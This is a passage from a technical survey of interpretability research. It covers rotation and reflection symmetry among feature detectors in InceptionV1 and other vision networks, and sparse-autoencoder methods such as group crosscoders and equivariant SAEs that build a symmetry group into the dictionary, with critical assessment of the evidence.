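| Rotation, repeating after 180° | line detectors | early layers |
| Scale | circle detectors | small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | detectors for one colour surrounded by its opposite | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | detectors for one colour beside its opposite | early layers |
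| Left-right reflection | dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | middle layers |

High-low frequency detectors fire on fine texture on one side and smooth or coarse texture on the other, such as where a sharply focused bird meets a blurred background. Line detectors repeat after a rotation of 180 degrees because it leaves a line looking the same. Some detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

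Scaled copies of a feature are mostly in different layers, so enlarging a circle would shift the response from one layer to another. Unlike the matrix $P$ for the four edge detectors, this shift does not permute neurons within a layer.

In the colour contrast family, changing the hues can have the same effect as rotating the pattern. For a detector with green on the left and purple on the right, shifting both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps the colours, and so does rotating the pattern by 180 degrees. If the family covered 8 hues and 8 orientations, the 64 combinations would describe only 32 different detectors. An analyst who treated the two transformations as independent would search for twice as many detectors as could exist.

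Mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers, where rotated sets are rarer. *Zoom In* describes one example, in which the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways over three layers. The pathways inhibit each other, and the network then combines them into neurons that fire for a head facing either way. The network could have reached the same invariance more crudely, by responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

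### Rotating the stimulus

If a family really consists of rotated copies, turning an image should pass the response from one neuron to another. Let $\theta_i$ be the orientation at which curve detector $i$ fires most, $a_i(x)$ its activation on image $x$, and $R_\phi x$ the image turned by an angle $\phi$. The prediction is

$$a_j(R_\phi x) \approx a_i(x) \quad \text{whenever } \theta_j = \theta_i + \phi.$$

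Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested this on the ten curve detectors in the fifth layer, 3b. They took photographs that excited one detector, rotated them, and recorded how the whole family responded. Each neuron's activation formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As one neuron stopped firing, another started, and together the bumps covered the full circle.

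They then drew artificial curves to vary orientation and radius separately. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely perceptible changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the rule describes the broad shape of the response but not its fine detail.

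Cammarata and colleagues needed other evidence that the neurons detect curves, because the rotation test does not show what they detect. For neuron 379, one of the ten, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred angle. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves.

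However, the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To judge how much the weak responses matter, the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, which gives that level's share of the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. There is some support for this, because tracing which earlier neurons caused the response revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Still, 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the labels cover only one neuron and all come from Cammarata, who co-wrote the study.

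High-low frequency detectors are a useful second case because nobody had expected them. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found 15 of them in the fourth layer, 3a. They generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and the family covered all 360 degrees.

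They also found similar families in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50), always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a set of curve detectors that also spans the range of angles in the second layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

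### The same symmetry in the weights

The neurons in a family respond as rotated copies because the weights leading into them are roughly rotated copies. Let $a$ be a neuron in one layer, $b$ a neuron in the next, and $T$ the operation that replaces each neuron with its transformed counterpart. Olah and colleagues observed that

$$W_{a \to b} \approx W_{T(a) \to T(b)}.$$

Each $W$ is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two neurons, and a rotation also turns the grid. A group convolution enforces this equation exactly, whereas InceptionV1 learned to satisfy it approximately. The pattern of weights depends on whether $a$, $b$ or both change under the transformation.

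In the high-low frequency circuit, the output features rotate while the input features stay the same. Schubert and colleagues considered whether the network builds its oriented detectors by arranging unoriented parts differently for each one, or by combining parts that are already oriented. The weights mostly support the first explanation, since the strongest weights into every high-low frequency detector come from the same two clusters of neurons in the layer below.

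To check that the clusters were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the weights into a list of how much each earlier neuron contributes and a map of where it contributes. This produced two combinations of neurons, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. A detector adds the high-frequency signal on one side and subtracts it on the other, and does the reverse with the low-frequency signal. Since $T(a) = a$ for these combinations, the next detector in the family has the same map, but rotated.

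The colour contrast neurons feed a circuit whose inputs depend on orientation but whose output does not. The output neuron detects, for example, a green spot surrounded by purple, which looks the same at every angle. At the spot's right-hand rim, green is on the left and purple on the right. The contrast detector for that arrangement therefore has positive weights on the right of the grid and negative weights on the left, where the colours are reversed. The contrast detector a quarter-turn further on has its positive weights at the top. Rotating the image moves each piece of the rim and also changes which contrast detector it excites, but the weights are arranged so that the total stays the same. Olah and colleagues note that this is the weight pattern of the high-low circuit with inputs and outputs exchanged.

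When early curve detectors feed later ones, both the input and output features vary in orientation. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. Each later detector receives positive weights from the early detector at its own orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from the one at the opposite orientation. If we ignore the positions within the grid, the weights are close to the circulant matrix that the $C_4$ constraint produced for four edge detectors, with $w_0$ positive and $w_2$ negative.

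The negative weights may also explain why 3b lacks a weak response found in earlier layers. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, and Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. Suppose a curve at 0 degrees produces an activation of 10 in the early 0-degree detector and an echo of 2 in the early 180-degree detector. If each later detector has a weight of 1 from the early detector with the same orientation and −1 from the opposite one, the later 0-degree detector receives $10 - 2 = 8$. The later 180-degree detector receives $2 - 10 = -8$, which ReLU sets to zero, removing the echo.

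Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading of the weights more strictly in *Curve Circuits* by building curve detectors with weights set by hand. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm they describe is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing else. The four curve detectors in the example above are less typical, because Olah and colleagues chose them for their clean weights and even spacing.

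### Predicting the features of an equivariant network

Researchers who sort neurons by eye can easily fool themselves, so Olah and colleagues wanted a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If the families reflect what the task requires, a network with rotation built in should learn the same ones. They used ImageNet to train a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, forcing half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation.

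In the layer corresponding to 3b, the researchers found counterparts of four large families: detectors for curves, boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out), and fur parting in a particular direction. They had not tuned the network, and they described its test accuracy as "abysmal".

The architecture guarantees the 16 copies, but training determines what they detect, so only the detected patterns count as evidence. Curves were a fairly safe prediction, since *Zoom In* reports curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model its authors had examined carefully, though it acknowledges that its evidence across models is anecdotal. Divots and parted fur are more specific, so finding them again is stronger evidence.

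But the same researchers who made the prediction also judged the matches, by eye and in a single network. They did not report how many of that network's features had no counterpart in InceptionV1. A blind matching exercise with a count of failures would have been much more convincing. The network's poor accuracy is a smaller problem for the prediction, since the features appeared anyway, but we still don't know whether a well-trained equivariant network would have the same families. Given the lack of tuning, the poor accuracy is also weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost by building rotation in.

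In *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, Theodosis and Ba (2022) trained an ordinary network and two rotation-equivariant ones on CIFAR-10 and found similar-looking filters in the first layer of all three. This small, independent comparison was also judged by eye, and it concerns edge-like filters, which vision networks learn so reliably that a mismatch would have been surprising.

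### Missing members

Olah and colleagues describe the ten curve detectors as transforming approximately under $C_{10}$. An exact $C_{10}$ family would have a detector every 36 degrees, but the real one has two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons in 3b, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to recover more curve detectors in the gaps.

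In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether the separate detectors are the right unit of analysis. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose dictionary consists of small blocks of directions instead of single directions. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves at every angle. As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop, and they conclude that the individual neurons all read from this loop. On their account, the network still encodes a curve even when no single neuron responds most strongly to its angle.

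They split the loop into Fourier harmonics, where harmonic $\omega$ completes $\omega$ cycles while the curve makes one full turn. The first three harmonics carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. These harmonics are again the irreps of rotation. The first behaves like the arrow from the edge-detector example, and the second repeats after the curve turns 180 degrees.

The dominance of low harmonics is consistent with both a loop and a list of detectors. If evenly spaced neurons have the same smooth bump $t(\theta)$, shifted to different angles, their joint activations also trace a loop, and the variance in each harmonic is proportional to the squared size of that harmonic in $t$. A smooth bump consists mainly of low harmonics, so low harmonics dominate the variance. In that case, the two accounts are different coordinates for the same activations, just as four edge detectors are equivalent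 to an average, an arrow and an alternating pattern. The loop is the more convenient description when the neurons are unevenly spaced, because it doesn't require an explanation for each gap.

Fel and colleagues also suggest that families that wrap at 180 degrees read from the second harmonic. That fits, but the wrapping has a simpler explanation for line detectors, because a line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line.

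### Irregular wiring and families without a group

The weight symmetry has exceptions. Neuron 181 in the third layer, which feeds the high-low frequency detectors, already detects a contrast between textures and so has an orientation of its own. Schubert and colleagues found that it contributes to the detectors like an ordinary high-frequency neuron. If it contributed through its orientation instead, its weights into one of the detectors should form a positive stripe down the middle.

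Finding the families was also slow. Olah and colleagues had to study individual neurons closely and use their own judgement to decide which ones belonged together. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, has since automated part of the search.

Some of the catalogued variations do not come from a group. InceptionV1 has versions of a dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and versions of other features for humans and for dogs. A model trained on photographs of places has versions of features for different camera perspectives. Olah and colleagues include these because they seem to be essentially the same phenomenon, and the resemblance may well help an analyst browsing neurons. But no standard operation lengthens the snout in any image, and lengthening it repeatedly never leads back to the start. Without a defined transformation, an analyst has no equation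 to test and cannot predict which members are missing.

### Why rotation families thin out with depth

By the sixth layer, 4a, curve detectors have begun to give way to detectors for particular objects. One neuron there resembles an upward-facing curve detector but has odd responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues interpret it as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions. People rarely photograph cups upside down, so rotated copies of this detector would be of little use to the network.

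Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, tested the influence of the training photographs directly. They trained 12 copies of VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, on ImageNet photographs: four on upright images, four on images turned by 22.5 degrees and four on images turned by 45. A circular mask hid the images' straight borders. They then measured how well each layer could distinguish small changes in orientation, using the Fisher information

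$$I(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)},$$

where $f_i(\theta)$ is neuron $i$'s average response to orientation $\theta$ and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of that response. A neuron contributes most where its response changes steeply and reliably.

If the network treated every orientation equally, $I(\theta)$ would be flat. In a standard pretrained VGG-16 it was nearly flat in the first layer, but later layers had peaks close to vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations in photographs. The peaks grew with depth, though Henderson and Serences caution that this pattern may depend on their test images. In the networks trained on rotated photographs, the peaks rotated too, so the square pixel grid cannot be the main cause. Henderson and Serences also found more neurons, with narrower responses, at the common orientations. A family crowded around certain orientations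 in this way cannot map exactly onto itself under rotation, and similar crowding may explain some of the uneven spacing in InceptionV1.

The final convolutional layer of InceptionV1 has almost no rotation symmetry. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues found that its weights form horizontal stripes, so the filters distinguish up from down but largely ignore position from left to right. When they retrained the network on photographs turned by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. The same happened in two other architectures. A left-right reflection leaves horizontal stripes unchanged, but a quarter-turn does not. Photographs have much the same bias, since a street looks ordinary when mirrored but not when turned on its side. This bias probably explains why mirrored pairs remain common in the middle layers after most of the rotated families have disappeared.

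## Dictionary learning that uses a symmetry group

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for directions instead of neurons, so they can help fill the gaps in the rotated families that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. But an ordinary SAE doesn't use symmetry, so researchers have built the symmetry group into the dictionary, either to sort features into families or to stop the SAE from learning the same feature many times.

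### The missing curve detectors

If superposition explains why layer 3b has no curve neurons for some angles, the missing detectors should exist as directions in the layer's activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tests this with SAEs trained on five early layers.

Gorton sampled activations at ten positions per ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce very little activation. Training covered 5 billion activation vectors in about 500 passes through the data. The dictionary for layer 3b had eight directions per neuron. To save computation, it covered only one of the layer's several parallel branches, the 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

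Gorton then showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, the same test that Cammarata and colleagues had used on neurons. Some of the SAE's features closely matched known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding most strongly at angles where no neuron did. This is decent evidence, because the synthetic curves were not used in training and the curve family determined in advance which angles mattered. However, Gorton only presents examples and doesn't count how many gaps the SAE filled or left open.

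The SAE also split up neuron 359 in layer 3b, which had puzzled earlier researchers and responds to curves in two very different orientations. The neuron split mainly into three features: a curve detector for each orientation and a double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew, which fits the suspicion.

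Restricting the SAE to one branch was less safe than Gorton had assumed. In a later SAE trained on all of 3b's branches, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 neurons. Curve detectors were among the most specialised features, so the original findings still hold, but an SAE trained on one branch will miss features that the network spreads over several.

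An SAE might fill the gaps even if the network has no separate detectors there. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a plain circle, which has no preferred angles. The loss kept falling as the SAEs used more latents (the units of an SAE's code), each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. If InceptionV1 encodes curve orientation as a continuous loop, an SAE would learn detectors all the way round it. The new features would then show that the network encodes curves at the missing angles, but the number of detectors would depend on the SAE's size.

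Such tiling could also waste latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a continuous shape of this kind, and an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling early. Responses to real curves vary in strength as well as angle, which looks more like the second case. Michaud and colleagues do not settle which case applies to real networks.

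Fel and colleagues recovered the whole curve family with one block of directions, and they consider the separate detectors an artefact of the SAE. They tested their method on synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other known shapes. A single block recovered 93–97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE that could use as many directions as the shape had dimensions. To check whether the second and third harmonics of the InceptionV1 loop were noise, they replaced everything beyond the first harmonic with noise of equal size. Those two harmonics then held 0.04% of the variance each, compared with 18% and 12% in the real data. This rules out noise, but the harmonics could still come from a row of separate detectors.

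### Why an ordinary SAE learns four copies

Sparse coding, the method from which SAEs descend, also tends to learn one feature many times. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) criticized it in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* for filling its dictionary with near-identical edge detectors at different positions, scales and orientations.

The SAE loss explains why. Suppose an edge of strength 1 appears equally often at four orientations, so the activations of the four edge detectors are $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,0,1)$. Let the sparsity penalty be $\lambda = 0.1$. A latent pointing along one of these vectors can reconstruct that orientation perfectly with a coefficient of 1, which costs 0.1. An orientation without a latent goes unreconstructed and costs 1. (Shrinking the coefficient slightly would lower the loss a little further, which makes no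 difference here.) With $n$ such latents the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(n) = \frac{0.1\,n + (4-n)}{4},$$

which is 0.775 for one latent, 0.55 for two, 0.325 for three and 0.1 for four. Training therefore has a reason to add a latent for every orientation.

The SAE could also use the irreps from the first section, with latents for the average, the alternating pattern and the rotating pair. These would reconstruct the activations equally well, but writing $(1,0,0,0)$ in unit-length irrep directions takes coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, so the sparsity penalty is 0.171 instead of 0.1. The loss is therefore lower with four rotated copies.

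Bergstra and colleagues represented each filter separately from its position, scale and orientation. With this approach, a dictionary containing a single edge detector outperformed standard sparse coding. *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding* (2018) applies the idea to image patches that are each the sum of two rotated copies of one pattern. A dictionary with one element recovers the pattern, while an ordinary dictionary needs more elements or more coefficients to avoid large errors.

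Both methods work on pixels, where a programmer knows how to rotate a filter. Nobody knows in advance how rotating an image changes a direction in a network's activations, so this has to be learned from data. A method can store the rotated versions of every direction, or learn a single rule that maps any direction to its rotated version.

### Group crosscoders

Gorton's group crosscoder stores every version. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from one shared code, and researchers first used it to find the same feature in different layers of a network. In a group crosscoder, the sets are the activations on transformed copies of one image. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector at one point of image $x$, then

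$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a(gx) = \sum_i c_i\, w_i^{(g)} + b^{(g)},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g \in G} \|a(gx) - \hat a(gx)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i\, \|w_i\|_2 .$$

The encoder receives only the untransformed image. The decoder has one block of weights per transformation, so feature $i$ has a list of directions $w_i$, one for each $g$. The first block contains each feature's direction in the original image, and the others predict the network's activations for the same piece of image after each rotation or reflection. For this to work, the sampled point has to move with the image, and a circular mask keeps the point away from the borders.

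With the four quarter-turns, the feature for edges at 0 degrees would have the blocks $(v_0, v_{90}, v_{180}, v_{270})$, where $v_\theta$ is the direction for an edge at angle $\theta$. The feature for edges at 90 degrees would have $(v_{90}, v_{180}, v_{270}, v_0)$. If the four directions are at right angles, the ordinary cosine similarity of the two lists is 0, yet moving the blocks of the second list along by one place makes the lists identical. Gorton therefore compares features by

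$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G}\; \cos(w_i,\; g\,w_j),$$

where $g$ rearranges the blocks of $w_j$ without changing the numbers inside them. A score near 1 means that the two features are transformed copies of each other, and the $g$ that achieves the maximum gives the transformation.

The blocks of a single feature also reveal its own symmetry. The blocks of a line repeat after half a turn, as $(l_0, l_{90}, l_0, l_{90})$, whereas the four blocks of a curve all differ. The cosine similarities between blocks, in the ideal case, are

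$$\text{line: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{curve: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Gorton trained a group crosscoder on layer 3b with the 32-element dihedral group, which has 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. The similarity plot for a line feature had the extra diagonal stripes that mark a 180-degree symmetry, while curve features matched themselves only after a full turn. An analyst can therefore see from the plot how often a feature repeats as it rotates, which Olah and colleagues had to judge from pictures.

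Gorton looked for families by computing $S_{ij}$ for all pairs of features and plotting the result with UMAP, which places similar points close together. The clusters largely matched the families that earlier researchers had proposed for this layer. One cluster ran gradually from rounded divots to sharp corners. The same kind of plot for an ordinary SAE showed some structure among the curve detectors but blurrier boundaries between families.

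This evidence is mostly visual. Gorton reports no score for how well the clusters match the earlier families. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is also uneven, because the crosscoder plot used similarity maximised over 32 transformations while the SAE plot used plain cosine similarity. Maximising over rotations pulls rotated copies together by design, so some of the sharper clustering in the crosscoder plot must come from the measure.

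A fairer baseline would record how strongly each feature of an ordinary SAE fires on all 32 versions of many images, then compare those records using the same kind of rearrangement. Gorton worked on this approach before turning to crosscoders and describes it in an appendix, but does not include the results. The approach needs no new dictionary, though the records become very long. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much the special training contributes beyond the similarity measure.

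A group crosscoder still learns a separate feature for each orientation in the untransformed photographs, so it does not make the dictionary smaller. With this group, its decoder is 32 times as large as an ordinary one.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the other route and learned one rule for all directions. They have since extended the method to more networks and to reflections. In the current version they modify the linear representation hypothesis. Let $\psi(x)$ be the network's activations, and choose one canonical image $x$ from each orbit, such as the photograph as it was taken. Then

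$$\psi(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,D_i .$$

The strengths $z_i$ stay the same at every orientation, while the matrix $\rho(g)$ transforms all the directions $D_i$ together. In the four-edge example, one latent with $D = (1,0,0,0)$ can represent all four images. Its strength is 1 in each image, and powers of the permutation matrix $P$ give the other three directions.

Training has two independent parts. One learns a matrix $M$ that plays the role of $\rho$ for a quarter-turn $g$, by minimising

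$$\mathbb{E}_{x,p}\,\|\psi(g^p x) - M^p\,\psi(x)\|_2^2, \qquad p = 1, \dots, 4.$$

For a true group representation, $M^4$ would be the identity. Erdogan and Lucic did not enforce this in the original version, but the term with $p = 4$ pushes $M^4$ towards the identity because four quarter-turns restore the image.

The other part trains an SAE to ignore the transformation. Its encoder $E$ keeps only the $k$ largest latents, a design called TopK, and Erdogan and Lucic tried three losses for making it invariant. Canonical reconstruction asks the SAE to rebuild the canonical activations whichever version of the image it receives:

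$$\mathbb{E}_{x,p}\,\|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(g^p x)))\|_2^2 .$$

Latent invariance instead penalises differences between the codes for transformed copies of an image, while output invariance lets the codes vary but penalises differences between the reconstructions. To reconstruct the activations on an image after $p$ quarter-turns, one encodes them, decodes the code to the canonical version and multiplies the result by $M^p$.

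Erdogan and Lucic found that the usual one-layer encoder may fail to become invariant, and they used two layers. Schur's lemma suggests a reason. An invariant code should record the strengths 8 and 4 for both the activations $(8,4,0,0)$ and the turned activations $(0,8,4,0)$. But a linear readout whose value doesn't change under a quarter-turn must weight all four detectors equally, so it can measure only their average. Distinguishing $(8,4,0,0)$ from $(6,6,0,0)$ at every orientation requires comparing the detectors with one another, which takes an extra nonlinear step.

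The hypothesis has a limit when one image contains the same pattern at several angles. For example, an image with activations $(8,4,0,0)$ contains edges towards both the right and the top. Since $\rho(g)$ rotates everything in the image together, one latent at a single rotation can't represent both edges, so the dictionary needs two. Upright photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, so an equivariant SAE would still need most of the copies in those families and would merge only those that come from rotating the whole image. *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding* gives each pattern its own angle, so it can also merge copies that occur in the same image.

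Another complication concerns the matrix $M$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers what happens to an SAE when an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the activations. Changing the encoder and the dictionary to match keeps the codes exactly the same. But the reconstruction error is also multiplied by $A$, and its length stays the same for every possible error only if $A$ is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles.

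The permutation $P$ is orthogonal, but a learned $M$ may not be. If the 90-degree detector fires twice as strongly as the others for the same edge, a quarter-turn doubles the first activation as it moves to the second place and halves the second as it moves to the third. Four quarter-turns still restore the original activations, but a single one doubles any error in the first activation. An SAE that reconstructs the canonical activations well may therefore do worse at other orientations.

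### How much the learned matrix explains

Erdogan and Lucic tested the linear rule on five networks. Two were small autoencoders, one fully connected and one convolutional, which they trained to compress synthetic images with one of eight shapes in each quadrant. The third was a vision transformer pretrained on other data, which they ran on the same images. The other two were ZooBot, a convolutional network pretrained on a million galaxy images, and DinoBloom, a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 images of blood cells.

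The score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the transformed activations that the prediction explains. The baseline sets $M$ to the identity, which predicts that the activations don't change. The last column below gives the share of the baseline's unexplained variance that $M$ explains, $(R^2_M - R^2_I)/(1 - R^2_I)$.

| Network, under quarter-turns | Learned $M$ | Doing nothing | Share of the remainder explained |
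|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ZooBot (galaxies) | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom (blood cells) | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

For the two small autoencoders, a single matrix captures almost all of a rotation's effect. The vision transformer's score of 0.981 is less impressive because the baseline is already 0.950. Activations in the pretrained networks differ much more between images than between orientations, so even a useless rule scores well. In ZooBot and DinoBloom, the linear rule does not capture more than half of the change that rotation causes. That remaining change may follow a nonlinear rule or no consistent rule.

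Adding reflections changed these scores only slightly. The resulting dihedral group, which has 8 elements, is the largest group for which Erdogan and Lucic report results on a real network. $M$ has the same number of entries however many rotations it generates, which should be an advantage over crosscoders for large groups, but they leave continuous rotations to future work.

### Better probes, often with worse reconstruction

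Erdogan and Lucic first tested the SAEs on synthetic activations with known features, in orbits of up to 32 elements. Equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions and detected the features better than ordinary SAEs and group crosscoders did, but their reconstruction was worse. They used far fewer parameters than the crosscoders or the widened versions of the ordinary SAEs. These data follow the modified hypothesis by construction, so the results show that the method works when its assumption holds.

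The results also depend somewhat on the choice of canonical images. With randomly chosen images, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. Detecting a feature from a single latent was much less reliable, with F1 scores from 0.29 to 0.73. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed features and false alarms.

On the shapes images, they defined 180 yes-or-no questions about whether a shape is present, in a given orientation, in a given position, or both. For each question, they selected the few latents that differed most between positive and negative images, reconstructed the activations from those latents alone, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the reconstructions. The table gives F1 scores with four latents under quarter-turns, averaged over the two autoencoders and the vision transformer. The table's equivariant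 SAE was trained with canonical reconstruction and $k = 8$.

| Question | Ordinary SAE | Wider ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.664 | 0.659 | 0.734 |
| In this orientation? | 0.551 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| In this position? | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.430 |
| In both? | 0.351 | 0.317 | 0.507 |

The gap narrows as the probes get more latents. With 16 latents and reflections included, the wider ordinary SAE scored highest on position, with 0.639 compared to 0.599 for the best equivariant SAE.

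The comparison on orientation favors the equivariant SAE, so its large advantage there should be discounted. Its code leaves out the orientation, and reconstruction restores it by multiplying by $M^p$, where the experimenter supplies $p$. All the shapes in each image turn together, so $p$ nearly determines the orientation of any shape present. The ordinary SAEs have to encode that information in their latents. This difference probably explains why the equivariant SAE scores about as well on orientation as on presence, while the ordinary SAEs score much worse on orientation. The comparison on presence is fairer, and the gain there is smaller, at 0.07.

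The galaxy and blood-cell experiments avoid this problem because the labels do not depend on orientation and the probes take the code directly as input. The datasets contained 10,000 galaxy images in 4 classes and 41,906 cell images in 18 classes. Equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate probes on both datasets. On galaxies, these probes matched the accuracy of probes trained on the network's own activations once the SAEs had enough latents.

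Yet ordinary SAEs reconstructed the activations better on both datasets and for the vision transformer on shapes. Equivariant SAEs tended to reconstruct better only on the two small autoencoders. Among the equivariant SAEs trained on galaxies, the one that used latent invariance reconstructed best but gave the worst probes. On blood cells, latent invariance gave the best probes, so an analyst cannot use these results to choose the loss in advance.

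An SAE with lower reconstruction error can be less useful because reconstruction error counts every difference in the activations equally, including those caused by orientation. An ordinary SAE with 8 active latents has to use some of its capacity to encode how a blood cell is oriented on the slide. An invariant SAE can use all 8 for properties of the cell, which makes it more useful to a classifier of cell types even though its reconstruction error is higher.

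Noise in the benchmark is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six ways of scoring SAEs on language models. The most reliable was a form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin re-evaluated one SAE with new random seeds. But even this benchmark did not reliably separate SAEs of similar design, and on several others the best-scoring design changed with each of three training seeds. The differences among the three invariance losses on shapes, often about 0.01, are therefore too small to interpret. Chanin also found that reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any of the benchmarks, but it may still measure the wrong thing.

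### Does the network use these features?

Accurate probes on an SAE's latents are weak evidence that the SAE has found the features a network computes with. Classifying images doesn't require an SAE, because a probe can read the activations directly. In their first experiments, Erdogan and Lucic treat the accuracy of such direct probes as the upper bound, and probes on their SAEs mostly stay below it. For language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that probing SAE latents gave no improvement over ordinary methods across more than 100 datasets. An equivariant SAE therefore has to be justified by its few latents being easier to understand, which probe accuracy measures only indirectly.

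Probes can work well even on a dictionary that has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random initial weights. When probes could use five latents, they did only 3–8% worse on the random versions. Comparing the equivariant SAE with a random dictionary that has the same two-layer encoder and invariance loss would show how much of the gain comes from the dictionary's directions.

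A further doubt is that the invariance may belong to the two-layer encoder rather than to the network under study. The encoder is itself a small network, and training rewards it for giving the same code to rotated images. It can learn to connect the activations for an edge at 0 degrees with those for an edge at 90 degrees even if no later layer of the original network does. The comparison between methods is still fair, because the ordinary SAEs in the current experiments also have two-layer encoders. To test whether the original network shares the invariance, one could change the activations along a learned direction $D_i$ and its transformed copies, and check whether the network's output changes consistently at every orientation. Erdogan and Lucic's experiments measure probing and reconstruction, neither of which settles this.

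The group crosscoder has less of this problem because its encoder is linear apart from the ReLU and receives only the original image, and the transformed blocks must predict activations that the network actually produced. These blocks still do not show that later layers process the members of a family in the same way.

Invariance also hurts performance on tasks that depend on the transformation. In Erdogan and Lucic's first experiments, probes on the invariant code did worse on questions about orientation and position. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) gives a general condition for avoiding such blind spots: apart from the identity, no transformation that leaves the code unchanged should be one that the task needs to detect. A rotation-invariant code meets this condition for identifying cell types but not for telling a 6 from a 9.

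Balogh works with language models, where the worry is that an SAE's code may barely change when a medical note says 8 doses instead of 3. The method trains on pairs of sentences that differ in a number, a negation or some other detail. If $D_i$ now stands for the relative change in the code for pair $i$, out of $K$ pairs with mean $\bar D$, the training loss includes the Gini coefficient

$$V = \frac{1}{2K^2 \bar D}\sum_{i,j} |D_i - D_j| ,$$

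which is zero when the code responds equally to every pair. On GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, this penalty lowered the coefficient by 0.23 to 0.29. The average response of the weakest fifth of pairs rose by 0.06 to 0.13, and reconstruction of ordinary text hardly changed. $V$ alone would not be enough, because a code that responded equally weakly to everything would also score zero.

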